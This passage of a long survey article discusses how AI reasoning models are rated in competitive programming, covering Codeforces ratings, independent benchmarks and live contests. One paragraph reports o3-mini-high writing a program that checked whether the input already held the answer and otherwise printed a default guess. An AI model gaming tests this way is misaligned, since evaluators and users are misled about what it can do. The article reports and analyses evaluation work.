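Choosing 50 programs at random would have scored 156 points on average, so the selection method added 57 points. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per task, without a selection method, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold threshold of 359.71. About half of the points came from two of the six tasks, *Nile* with 100 and *Message* with 79.64.

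The score of 362.14 is not comparable with a human gold medal, because the system relied on the judge to find the good programs. It does show that the model had written programs worth 149 points more than the ones the system picked out itself.

### o3 on the same six tasks

OpenAI then tested o3 on the IOI 2024 tasks after the contest. This time, the model received each task's original statement, with no division into subtasks, and wrote 1,024 programs per task. The system submitted the 50 programs on which the model had used the most computation. People still chose this selection rule, but it is far simpler than the one for o1-ioi and contains nothing specific to programming.

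| System | How it chose programs | Submissions per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | at random | 50 | 156 (average) |
| o1-ioi | clustering and reranking | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | no selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | most computation spent | 50 | 395.64 |

o3 beat the gold threshold by about 36 points within the normal submission limit. Its chains of thought included some of the checks that OpenAI had built by hand for o1-ioi. On problems where an answer is hard to verify, o3 often did what good human contestants do, and compared its fast program's outputs with those of a slow but simple one.

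*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* shows one of these tests, for a problem about strings. o3's test generates random strings of up to four letters, using only *a* and *b*. For each string, the slow program lists every possible answer in order. The test then compares the first, middle and last answers on the list with the fast program's output and reports any mismatch. It found none in the example shown.

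OpenAI concluded that this learned self-checking had made the hand-built selection method unnecessary. o3's gold-medal score without that method supports this conclusion, but the results do not show how much of the improvement came from self-checking, because o3 had also had much more training. The version in this test was newer than the one rated 2724 and was trained on more recent data. OpenAI states that this data ended before IOI 2024 and that a search found none of the contest's problems in it.

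### What lies behind the rating of 2724

To estimate o3's rating, OpenAI simulated 12 Codeforces contests from December 2023 to August 2024, all open to Division 1 contestants and later than o3's training data. The model wrote 1,162 programs per problem, and a learned scoring function ranked them to choose the ten to submit. An appendix gives o3's results on each of the 102 problems, and the totals show how much this method helped.

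| Programs submitted per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One at random | 45% (average) |
| Ten at random | 61% (average) |
| The ten ranked highest out of 1,162 | 72% |

The rating of 2724 corresponds to the last row. On one problem rated 2300, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten random choices would have included a correct one about 5 percent of the time, but the scoring function ranked a correct program first. OpenAI says o3 needs no test-time strategies designed by people for coding. That is fair, since the scoring function is learned, but the rating still depends on generating over a thousand programs and ranking them. A single answer from the model would probably be weaker.

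o3 wasted few submissions. Of the 73 problems it solved, it solved 62 with the first program it submitted, whereas AlphaCode had needed 2.4 submissions per solved problem on much easier problems.

Its strengths also differed from those of a human with the same rating. It solved a problem rated 3400, for which 143 of its programs were correct. By the Elo formula, a contestant rated 2724 would have about a 2 percent chance of solving that problem. It failed on a problem rated 2000 because only one of its programs was correct and the scoring function did not pick it. The same contestant would have a 98 percent chance of solving that one. It solved none of the ten problems rated 3500.

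OpenAI estimated that o3 would rank among the 200 best active contestants. The very best humans did better, solving more than 85 percent of the problems in the contests they entered.

### DeepSeek-R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek built its main model, R1, in several stages that alternated between fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a rating for each stage. For comparison, the first row shows DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, built on the same base model.

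| Model | Main training step | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | ordinary chat training | 1134 | 58.7 |
| R1-Zero | reinforcement learning only | 1444 | 80.4 |
| R1, stage 1 | fine-tuning on a few thousand readable solutions | 1534 | 84.5 |
| R1, stage 2 | reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 1687 | 90.5 |
| R1, stage 3 | fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 1746 | 92.1 |
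| R1, final | reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 2029 | 96.3 |

About 600,000 of the examples in stage 3 were reasoning answers that the stage 2 model had generated and DeepSeek had judged correct.

R1's Codeforces rating rose by 283 points in the final training stage, more than in any earlier stage. DeepSeek calls the final improvements in code and mathematics marginal, which is true of LiveCodeBench, where the score rose from 64.6 to 65.9 percent. Part of the Codeforces rise may be noise, since the rating is based on only ten contests. If R1's results varied between contests as much as those of the models that Quan and colleagues tested, the rating has a standard error of roughly 100 to 160 points.

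R1's contests were also Div. 2 rounds, while OpenAI tested its models on Division 1 problems, so the two companies' ratings are not exactly comparable. DeepSeek measured OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini at 1820, while OpenAI had reported 1650. DeepSeek rated GPT-4o at 759, below OpenAI's 808, but placed it in the 24th percentile, while OpenAI had placed it in the 11th. The companies must have compared the model with different groups of people. A gap of 100 or 200 points between models from different papers therefore means little.

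This also applies to the claim that R1 matched o1. DeepSeek compared R1's rating of 2029 with a rating of 2061 for the December 2024 version of o1. The September version had been rated almost 400 points lower than the December one. DeepSeek took the 2061 figure from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China.

Even so, R1 is strong evidence that OpenAI's results came from a method that others could reproduce. DeepSeek reached a similar level independently, with a model that could not run code or use any other tool while solving a problem. Training R1 from its base model took 147,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which DeepSeek priced at $294,000, excluding the cost of the base model and earlier experiments. DeepSeek released R1's weights under a license that allows anyone to use them, so outsiders could test the model, which they could not do with the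 early version of o3.

### Objections from contestants

Many contestants were impressed by the results of OpenAI's o1-ioi in a Codeforces thread that sberens started in September 2024. One said the results were better than they had expected to see within four years, and several considered a gold-level IOI score more remarkable than a rating of 1807. Others asked what OpenAI had trained the model on and whether the comparison was unbiased.

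One user gave o1-mini, which was already public, five Codeforces problems rated 1600, and it solved three on the first try. This fits the 1650 rating OpenAI reported, since a contestant with that rating would solve about 57 percent of such problems, but five problems are far too few to confirm it. The model also solved five of the six problems the user tried from AtCoder's beginner contests. Others replied that these contests mostly use standard problems, and that o1-mini did much worse on AtCoder's harder ones.

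One commenter doubted that this type of AI could become a grandmaster, which requires a rating of 2400. The commenter argued, much as Davis had in 2022, that the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of reasoning steps. But a reasoning model can notice a wrong step and go back. Three months later, OpenAI announced a rating of 2727 for o3.

Codeforces users were more suspicious of that number, which OpenAI's paper later gave as 2724. raoxj (2024), in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*, complained that OpenAI had published almost nothing about how it calculated the rating, beyond a short passage in the o1 announcement. Another user, di_z, pointed out that nobody outside the company knew which problems o3 had solved, or whether they were new. di_z proposed that OpenAI enter its models in live Codeforces rounds, much as DeepMind had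 entered AlphaGo in public matches.

The February paper answered several of these questions. It names the 12 contests and gives the number of correct programs for every problem. OpenAI checked for contamination mainly by the contests' dates, and also searched the training data for the test problems. It left out one contest because an interactive problem made grading inconvenient, but otherwise used every later Division 1 problem it had access to, so it had little room to pick favorable contests.

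OpenAI also avoided giving o3 full credit for its speed. For each problem o3 solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the humans who solved it after the same number of failed attempts. According to OpenAI, using o3's real thinking time would have produced a higher rating. The model still had a slight advantage because it immediately received the full test results for each submission, not just the pretest results. This probably made little difference, since so few submissions failed.

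But OpenAI still ran all the Codeforces tests itself, on past contests, and it tested o3 on the IOI the same way. The main exception is o1-ioi's 213 points, which the system earned at the IOI through a portal that a member of the contest's technical committee had set up.

The paper also does not disclose how much computation o3 used. Its statement about speed assumes a cluster large enough to generate all the candidate programs at once. A different test, on abstract puzzles, gives a rough idea of the cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 cost $2,680 for 100 puzzles with six samples each, or about $27 per puzzle. A second run used 1,024 samples per puzzle and 172 times as much computation. Simon Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024) notes that the price of this run was undisclosed. If cost rose in proportion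 to computation, it would have been about $4,600 per puzzle. A contest problem may need more or less reasoning than a puzzle, but o3's contest results relied on a similar number of samples.

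## 2025–2026: Independent checks of the claimed ratings

OpenAI and DeepSeek calculated the ratings of their reasoning models themselves. From January 2025, other groups ran similar tests and got ratings that were lower, in some cases by about 600 points. Part of the difference comes from the tests rather than the models. A rating can change by hundreds of points depending on the contests, the number of attempts or the order of submissions, and it can vary as much between two runs of the same test.

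### CodeElo

In January 2025, Quan and colleagues published CodeElo, a benchmark that rated 33 models on 387 problems from 54 recent contests, with Codeforces judging every program. The group works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, so it was independent of OpenAI but not of every model it rated.

OpenAI's o1-mini ranked first with 1578, below the 1650 OpenAI had reported. That gap could easily be due to chance, since the average is uncertain by about 50 points. GPT-4o scored 668, which is 140 points below OpenAI's figure. Alibaba's own reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, came second with 1261, and no other model scored above 710.

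CodeElo averages a model's performance ratings over all 54 contests. Quan and colleagues contrast this with Codeforces, which they describe as moving a contestant's rating halfway toward each new performance rating. Both methods have the same expected value, but the halfway rule gives half the weight to the latest contest, so luck matters more. If single contests have variance $\sigma^2$, the variance $V$ of the halfway rating settles where

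$$V = \frac{V}{4} + \frac{\sigma^2}{4}, \quad \text{so} \quad V = \frac{\sigma^2}{3}$$

With a standard deviation of 400 points per contest, the halfway rating has a standard deviation of about 231, and the average over 54 contests has one of about 54. (The paper's appendix wrongly gives the halfway rating the full variance of a single contest, but averaging is better either way.)

The choice of contests affected the result more. Quan and colleagues left out Div. 1 rounds because most models could not solve even the easiest problems there. In the remaining rounds, o1-mini's average rating was 1906 in Div. 3, 1541 in Div. 2 and 1197 in rounds open to all divisions. Its overall rating of 1578 is close to its Div. 2 rating because 33 of the 54 contests were Div. 2 rounds.

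When free to choose a programming language, nearly all the models wrote Python more than 95 percent of the time, while about 80 percent of a sample of human submissions were in C++. Every model that Quan and colleagues compared in both languages got a higher rating in C++, which runs faster. Benchmarks that accept only Python, such as APPS and the original LiveCodeBench, may therefore understate what a model could do in a contest.

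### LiveCodeBench Pro

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a harder benchmark, with the help of olympiad medalists. By 25 April 2025 it had 584 problems, mostly from Codeforces, the ICPC and IOI-level contests. The team collected each problem while its contest was running, before solutions appeared online, and left out LeetCode. They sorted the problems by Codeforces difficulty into easy (up to 2000), medium (up to 3000) and hard (above 3000). Each model had one attempt per problem, in C++, with no tools.

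| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1777 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 36.6% | 1.4% | 0% | 992 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.9% | 0% | 0% | 889 |
| GPT-4o | 9.9% | 0% | 0% | 592 |

The easy and medium percentages all match whole numbers of problems out of 71, so these scores probably come from about 71 problems per level rather than the full set. If so, a single problem changes a score by 1.4 percentage points.

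The zeros on hard problems, which drew the most attention, are expected given the models' ratings. By the Elo formula, a contestant rated 2116, the same as o4-mini-high, has a 0.6 percent chance of solving a problem rated 3000, so a human with that rating would most likely have scored zero too. Another model of the time, o3, had solved a problem rated 3400 in OpenAI's own test, but Zheng and colleagues did not test it.

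o4-mini-high's 53.5 percent on medium problems is more surprising. A contestant with its rating of 2116 would be expected to solve that many only if the problems' ratings averaged about 2090, near the bottom of the medium range. So the model probably did better on medium problems than a human with the same rating, and worse on easy ones.

### What the medalists found

The medalists labeled each problem with the techniques it requires, and the team grouped the labels by the kind of thinking involved. "Knowledge-heavy" problems are much easier for someone who knows a standard method. In *Substring 2*, for example, the task is to find the smallest number of digits to change in a binary string T so that it appears inside a longer string S. With strings of up to a million digits, comparing T with S at every position can take 250 billion steps. A contestant who knows the fast Fourier transform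 can count the mismatches at all positions at once.

"Logic-heavy" problems need a long derivation, as many dynamic programming problems do. "Observation-heavy" problems, such as *Colouring Game*, depend on a single insight. The game starts with a row of red and blue cells. Alice chooses two neighboring cells, at least one of them red, and paints both white. Bob does the same with at least one blue cell, and whoever cannot move loses. If one color has more cells, its player wins. If the numbers are equal, only the stretches where red and blue alternate matter. A table of small cases shows that the values of these stretches eventually repeat every 34 cells. The program takes about twenty lines, but the contestant has to think of making the table and notice the pattern.

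The models were strongest on knowledge-heavy and logic-heavy problems. o4-mini-high performed above grandmaster level in combinatorics, dynamic programming and segment trees (a data structure for answering questions about ranges of a list). Most models rated below 1500 on game theory, greedy and other observation-heavy problems. Every model except o4-mini-high also rated below 1500 on problems that require handling many cases separately, because the models kept missing edge cases.

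CodeElo had seemed to show the opposite for dynamic programming, where the models it tested did badly. But it compared the share of problems solved, and dynamic programming problems tend to be hard. In LiveCodeBench Pro their average difficulty is 2431, compared with 1578 for "ad hoc" problems, which fit no standard technique. Zheng and colleagues corrected for difficulty by estimating a separate rating for each topic. o4-mini-high solved only 37 percent of the segment tree problems, but these were so hard that the result corresponds to a rating of 2495. It solved 75 percent of the "two pointers" problems, which involve scanning a list from two positions, and that corresponds to a rating of 1923.

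Reasoning helped most where the models were already strong. DeepSeek-R1's rating was nearly 1400 points higher than DeepSeek-V3's in combinatorics and about 700 higher in segment trees, but game theory was among the topics with the smallest gains. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse in game theory with reasoning turned on than without it.

The medalists also compared 125 failed submissions from o3-mini with 125 from humans of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of its algorithms than the humans and 25 fewer in implementation. Its programs almost never crashed, and only the humans made mistakes in input or output format. But 45 more of o3-mini's programs failed the examples in the problem statement, largely because it could not run its code before submitting.

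This comparison probably exaggerates the difference in reasoning. A human with no idea how to solve a problem usually submits nothing, but o3-mini always produced a program, so its errors of logic include failures on problems that a human would have left blank.

o4-mini-high's rating fell to about 1500 on interactive problems, in which a program sends queries to the judge while it runs and must work out hidden information from the replies. On one such problem, from the 2025 ICPC Asia Pacific Championship, o3-mini-high wrote a program that checked whether the input already contained the answer, as it does when people test such problems in "hack mode", and otherwise printed a default guess instead of trying to work out the hidden expression. In another attempt, o3-mini-high thought for less than a minute and wrote a program that could handle only the simplest case. Researchers have since built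 *InteractBench* (2026), a separate benchmark for problems that withhold information.

### Repeated attempts and tools

For models with a published claim, the independent ratings compare as follows.

| Model | Maker's rating | Quan and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 668 | 592 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1134 | – | 557 |
| o1-mini | 1650 | 1578 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2029 | – | 1442 |
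| o4-mini | 2719 | – | 2116 |

OpenAI had given o4-mini a terminal and several attempts per problem. To separate the two effects, Zheng and colleagues gave the model more attempts but no terminal. At medium reasoning effort, its rating rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten. Three of the five topics that improved most were game theory, greedy algorithms and case work, where a model can guess a rule and be right by luck. The model solved no hard problems, regardless of the number of attempts.

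That was still about 400 points below OpenAI's figure, a gap that Zheng and colleagues attributed mainly to the terminal. A model with a terminal can fix compilation errors, check its program against a slow but simple one, and calculate small cases to look for a pattern, as in *Colouring Game*. o4-mini-high made an unusual number of compilation errors without one, perhaps because it had learned to rely on a compiler in training.

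The terminal probably helped, but nobody in this test measured by how much. DeepSeek-R1 worked without tools in both tests, yet Zheng and colleagues rated it 587 points lower than DeepSeek had. Differences in contests, attempts and scoring can therefore produce a gap about as large as o4-mini's 603 points without any tools. Zheng and colleagues estimate that rating a model as if it could type infinitely fast adds 200 to 300 points, and their own method ignores speed.

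The scores from the launch of LiveCodeBench Pro are now far out of date. A third-party list, LLM Stats' *LiveCodeBench Pro*, gives Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026, a rating of 2887, 771 points above o4-mini-high's. A contestant with that rating would solve about a third of problems rated 3000. The site links to the wrong paper for the benchmark and lists only three models, so the exact rating is unreliable. But even if it is several hundred points too high, Gemini 3.1 Pro would still be well ahead of every model tested at launch.

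### How much a rating can move

DeepSeek later revised its rating for the same version of R1 from 2029 to 1530. In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) cited this 499-point drop as a reason to measure how much test conditions affect ratings. They collected 37 Codeforces contests from February to September 2025, with 260 problems and 13,691 tests. They then measured these effects for five reasoning models on eight of the contests, two from each division.

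| What changed | Largest shift | A smaller shift for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Order of submissions | 394 points, in one contest | 17 points on average for DeepSeek V3.1 |
| Contest division | 1,122 points | 554 points for MiniMax-M2 |
| Repeated run | 349 points, averaged over eight contests | 29 points for Kimi K2 |

The order matters because Codeforces deducts points for failed submissions before a correct one. Suppose a model writes nine programs for a problem, and three are correct. The model loses nothing if the evaluator submits a correct one first, but loses 300 points if all six wrong ones go first. The figure of 394 is the difference between these extremes in the contest where it was largest. For DeepSeek V3.1, the average difference was 17 points with three programs per problem and rose to 70 with more.

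An evaluator can remove this effect by averaging over every possible order. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report on a family of small Nvidia models, did this. With $k$ correct programs out of $N$, the expected number of failures before the first success is

$$\frac{N-k}{k+1}$$

In the example above this is 6/4, or 1.5 failed submissions, which costs 75 points.

DeepSeek V3.1's average was 1,122 points lower in two Div. 4 rounds, which are the easiest, than in two Div. 2 rounds (948 against 2070). Part of the effect of division seems to come from how the ratings are calculated. MiniMax-M2 and Kimi K2 both averaged 1500.5 in Div. 4, although Kimi K2 was more than 300 points better in Div. 1.

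The detailed tables in *Nemotron-Cascade* suggest why. Nemotron-Cascade-14B-Thinking placed first among more than 28,000 people in a Div. 4 round but was rated only 1522. By the Elo formula, first place in a field that size would give nearly 2800 even if everyone else were rated 1000. So the calculation must have a ceiling, apparently about 100 points above the highest rating allowed in the division. In 11 of Nvidia's 51 rounds, a perfect result would have earned at most about 1730.

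Codeforces Round 1028 had separate contests for Div. 1 and Div. 2. The same Nvidia model finished 5th of 18,314 in Div. 2, for a rating of 2018, and 135th of 956 in Div. 1, for a rating of 2673. But choosing only Div. 1 rounds would not reliably give higher ratings. The model reached 2631 in Round 1015, which was open to all divisions, but solved nothing in the Div. 1 contest of Round 1024, for a rating of 938. Wang and colleagues also found that it could solve a very hard problem and get stuck on a fairly easy one in the same contest. They saw it struggle with constructive and interactive problems, a weakness the medalists had also observed.

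LiveCodeBench Pro bases its ratings on problem difficulties instead of standings, which avoids this ceiling. It still rated Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1834 in Div. 3 and 1402 in Div. 1, so a difference of around 400 points between divisions is real for some models. Shifts above 1,000 are due more to the rating method and the small number of contests.

Luck has its largest effect in Div. 1, where a model may solve one problem or none. For DeepSeek V3.1, solving one problem in a Div. 1 round instead of none raised its rating for that round by 1,348 points, enough to move an eight-contest average by about 168. *When Elo Lies* recommends keeping the contests and the order of submissions fixed, and running each test several times. DeepSeek-R1's original rating of 2029 came from ten Div. 2 rounds, so a different choice of contests could explain much of the later drop.

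### Weak tests and official tests

The ratings in *When Elo Lies* may also be too high, because a language model wrote most of the test inputs and, as the paper acknowledges, the tests may miss unusual cases, even with an average of about 53 per problem. The correct outputs came from official solutions, and another model wrote the checking programs for problems with several valid answers.

Weak tests inflate scores most on the problems a model cannot solve. Suppose the tests accept one wrong program in ten. A model that solves 80 percent of easy problems and no hard ones then appears to solve 82 percent of the easy problems and 10 percent of the hard ones. If the hard problems are rated 3000, solving 10 percent of them corresponds to a rating of about 2620. The inflation grows with more attempts. If each wrong program has an independent one-in-ten chance of being accepted, a model given ten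 attempts at a problem it cannot solve gets at least one accepted 65 percent of the time.

Codeforces has strong tests partly because people try to break solutions. According to Zheng and colleagues, testers deliberately write wrong and slow programs to see whether the tests reject them, and the site adds inputs from successful hacks to the final tests. A benchmark can use these tests by submitting programs to the site, as CodeElo does, but it then depends on the site's permission and capacity.

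*LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by using olympiads that publish their tests. It has 403 problems from 72 contests in 14 informatics olympiads, held between 2023 and 2025, with an average of 60 official tests per problem. It awards partial credit by subtask and compares models' scores with those of the human contestants. Evaluators can run the whole benchmark offline.

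At its launch in October 2025, *LiveOIBench* covered 32 models and placed OpenAI's GPT-5 at the 81st percentile of human olympiad contestants. The July 2026 revision covers 34 models and puts GPT-5 at 81.76. The best open-weight model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, reached the 60th percentile. Olympiad contestants are a much stronger group than Codeforces users, so a given percentile is harder to reach among them than on Codeforces. Zou and colleagues found little sign of contamination when they checked release dates, the models' familiarity with the tasks, and similarities in code. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its result does not show what the best models of 2026 can do.

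Results on other olympiad tests vary widely with the set-up. In June 2025, the same month as the zeros in LiveCodeBench Pro, *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro would have won five bronze medals and one silver at past IOIs. The two results are compatible because a bronze medal in 2024 took only 217 of 600 points, which a contestant can collect from subtasks without fully solving the hardest problems. The older contests may also have been in the model's training data.

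*How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on three IOI tasks, with medium reasoning effort and one answer per task. The model had an advantage over the human contestants on only one task, but the contestants had five hours and up to 50 submissions per task. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), updated on 29 October, gives full marks to Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra and 95 percent to Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra took about 32 minutes and $6.50 per test. If the tasks were published before the models' training data was collected, the models may have earned some of these points from memory.

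### Cheating and the human yardstick

All Codeforces ratings for models depend on human results, and humans can now use models to cheat. Codeforces restricts the use of AI in its rounds, and Quan and colleagues interpreted this rule as also covering tests of models in live contests.

Cheating by human contestants would tend to make models look weaker. In the first section's example, a model that finished behind one of three people had a performance rating of about 2110. If the weakest of the three, rated 1500, had secretly used a strong model and also finished ahead, the first model's performance rating would have been about 1690. This effect fades as the cheater's rating rises to match their results. Cheating can also lower a problem's official difficulty, so a model gets less credit for solving it.

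The available evidence on how many people cheat, and how far they have shifted the ratings of honest contestants, is indirect. Zheng and colleagues found that models' ratings dropped sharply in the most recent contests they tested. o4-mini-high fell from above 2300 to about 1900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points within a few rounds, ending at about 1400. They suggested that problem setters might be choosing tasks that are hard for models to discourage cheating, or that the style of contests had changed. The drops could also be due to chance, since a model's rating varies so much from one contest to the next.

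## July–September 2025: AI systems at three world finals

Contestants had long asked AI laboratories to enter live contests instead of grading their own models on past ones. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI entered three. Its systems finished second in the Heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals and sixth at the IOI. At the ICPC World Finals, where Google DeepMind also took part, OpenAI's system solved more problems than any human team. The problems were new, so the systems could not have memorized the solutions. But the systems worked under slightly different conditions from the humans, and most of the information about them comes from the companies.

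### AtCoder: a contest without right answers

On 16 July, the finalists in Tokyo had ten hours for a single problem, AtCoder's *Group Commands and Wall Planning*. Between 10 and 100 robots start on a 30-by-30 grid, each with its own destination. Before the first move, a contestant's program may add walls and sort the robots into groups. Each operation then moves either one robot or a whole group one cell in a chosen direction. A robot stays put if a wall or another robot blocks it. The aim is to get every robot to its destination in as few operations as possible.

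Moving the 100 robots one at a time is an easy solution to find, but a poor one. It takes roughly 2,000 operations, because two random cells are about 20 moves apart on average. Group commands save operations, but the robots in a group keep their relative positions unless something blocks one of them. An added wall can hold one robot in place while the others move on. The grid has 1,740 places for a wall, which allows more than 10^500 layouts, so no program can try them all.

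A program's score on a test case is the number of operations plus 100 for every cell that a robot ends up away from its destination. Lower is better. AtCoder then converts the score to points by comparing it with the best score that any contestant achieved on the same case:

$$\text{points} = 10^9 \times \frac{\text{lowest score of any contestant}}{\text{own score}}$$

If the best program needs 250 operations and another needs 400, the second program gets 625 million points. If the second program leaves one robot a single cell short, its score rises from 400 to 500, which reduces its points to 500 million.

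Contestants can keep improving such a program until time runs out. AtCoder supplied the input generator, so they could score each new version on as many cases as they liked without needing the hidden tests. Such clear feedback suits an AI system that can write and test many versions.

The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) required at least five minutes between submissions, which allowed about 120 in ten hours, and did not penalize resubmission. According to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025), all participants used identical hardware that AtCoder provided. That hardware almost certainly did not include the chips that ran OpenAI's model.

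OpenAI's system worked for the full ten hours without human help, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. It started strongly, briefly lost the lead and caught up again. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer and former OpenAI employee who competes as Psyho, overtook it near the end.

AtCoder ranked the programs on 50 test cases during the contest and on 2,000 afterward. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025) gives the final scores as 1,812,272,558,909 points for Psyho and 1,654,675,725,406 for OpenAI, a margin of 9.5 percent. A program with the best score on all 2,000 cases would have received two trillion points, so Psyho averaged 91 percent of the maximum and OpenAI 83 percent. Very roughly, Psyho's scores were 10 percent worse than the best on each case, and OpenAI's were 21 percent worse.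 Other programs must have beaten Psyho's on many cases.

The result is hard to doubt, even though OpenAI sponsored the event. AtCoder ran the tests, and the problem statement included a cryptographic fingerprint of the list of random seeds for the final cases. If anyone had changed the list later, it would not have matched the fingerprint.

The Decoder reported that OpenAI had not revealed which model it used, while heise online, citing Ars Technica, described the model as comparable to o3 and specially adapted. The sources disagree on whether the AI faced eleven or twelve humans.

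AtCoder's administrator, Yoichi Iwata, attributed the human win to the AI's weakness in creative heuristics, though he thought it excelled at raw optimisation, according to a summary in Particle.news' *Human Programmer Edges Out OpenAI Model by 9.5% in AtCoder Finals*. The robot problem requires both. A contestant has to choose a general plan for the walls and groups and then tune the program that carries it out, and hours of tuning may not make up for a worse plan.

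The contest's length may also have helped the humans. AtCoder's *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* warns that generating many programs automatically and selecting the best can be extremely powerful in short contests. Ten hours gives a person time to abandon one plan and build another. Still, the result comes from one problem on one day, and a different problem could have reversed the order of the top two.

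AtCoder's rules of June 2025 had already restricted highly automated use of AI in its regular heuristic contests. AtCoder (2025) explained that results could otherwise come to depend on money and computing power. OpenAI's system competed in an exhibition match.

### The IOI: sixth among 330

At the IOI in Bolivia, OpenAI's system competed in an online track under the contestants' limits of five hours a day and 50 submissions per task. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reports that five of the 330 human participants scored higher. That put the system in the 98th percentile, up from the 49th for OpenAI's entry a year earlier.

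The method had also become simpler. For the 2024 contest, OpenAI had used a specially trained model and a hand-built selection procedure. In 2025 it used several general-purpose reasoning models and trained none of them for the IOI. Another model and a basic heuristic selected which of their programs to submit. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the best of these models was the one that had recently reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that the team had used it without changes.

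The 2025 result is stronger evidence than the gold-level score o3 got on the 2024 tasks after that contest had ended, because the 2025 tasks were new and the system had to finish in time. OpenAI did not report what the models would have scored with randomly chosen programs, so we can't tell from the result how much the selection step contributed.

The result is also weak evidence of what an ordinary user could have done at the time. GPT-5 reached only about the 82nd percentile on LiveOIBench, where the contestants were weaker overall than those at the IOI. OpenAI's entry combined several models, and the best of them was not publicly available.

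Outsiders could not rerun OpenAI's system, but they could try the same tasks, because the IOI (2025) task page includes the test data. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2026) criticizes companies for often keeping the methods behind their gold-medal claims secret, and reports a gold-level score on these tasks with a model that anyone can download. This result makes OpenAI's claim more plausible, though it cannot confirm the exact rank.

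### The ICPC World Finals: twelve out of twelve

On 4 September, 139 university teams competed in the ICPC World Finals in Baku, Azerbaijan, with five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12, and an advanced version of Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10. The official scoreboard (ICPC, 2025) lists only the university teams, so the table combines the scoreboard's figures for the four gold medalists with figures for the two AI systems.

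| Entrant | Problems solved | Submissions | Total time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | 20 | – |
| St. Petersburg State University | 11 | 21 | 1478 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 | 17 | 677 |
| University of Tokyo | 10 | 11 | 1116 |
| Beijing Jiaotong University | 10 | 18 | 1425 |
| Tsinghua University | 9 | 15 | 865 |

St. Petersburg, the top human team, solved its eleventh problem, G, on its third attempt in minute 298 of 300. Without that solution, it would have finished with ten problems and 1,140 penalty minutes, and Tokyo would have won.

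OpenAI's system consisted of GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model. Both wrote candidate programs, and the experimental model chose which to submit. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said that the company had trained no model specifically for the ICPC (quoted in Willison, 2025). GPT-5 answered 11 problems correctly, each on the first submission. The experimental model solved the hardest problem on its ninth submission.

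Reports conflict on which problem this was. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), an article on the following year's AtCoder finals, mentions in passing that no human team had solved it, which would make it Problem C. But a commenter in a Codeforces thread that jonathanirvings started understood OpenAI to be claiming that GPT-5 had solved C. In that case the hardest problem was probably G, which only two teams solved.

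One commenter in the thread worried that the system could have used its nine attempts at one problem to extract the hidden tests from the judge. Another replied that the ICPC judge reports only the type of verdict, such as "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded", and not which test failed. Eight failed attempts would therefore have given the system very little information. Over the whole contest, the system made one fewer submission than St. Petersburg.

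### Whether penalties affect the rankings

The official scoreboard includes the ICPC's 20-minute penalties for failed attempts. Tokyo's ten solving times, for example, add up to 1,096 minutes, and one failed attempt brings its total to 1,116.

OpenAI's eight failed submissions would have added 160 penalty minutes to its time. That would not have changed its place, because time only breaks ties and no university team solved 12 problems.

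Time matters more for Gemini's ranking, because Tokyo and Beijing Jiaotong also solved ten problems. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (2025), by Hanzhao Lin and Heng-Tze Cheng of Google DeepMind, gives a combined total of 677 minutes but does not state whether this includes penalties. Gemini also started ten minutes after the human teams, and the total may count from its own start. Gemini made 17 submissions, so at most seven failed on problems it solved, which would add at most 140 minutes in penalties. Counting from the human teams' start would add ten minutes for each of the ten problems, or 100 minutes. Even if both were left out, the corrected total would be at most 917 minutes, still well below Tokyo's, so Gemini would rank second among the human teams.

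### Problem C

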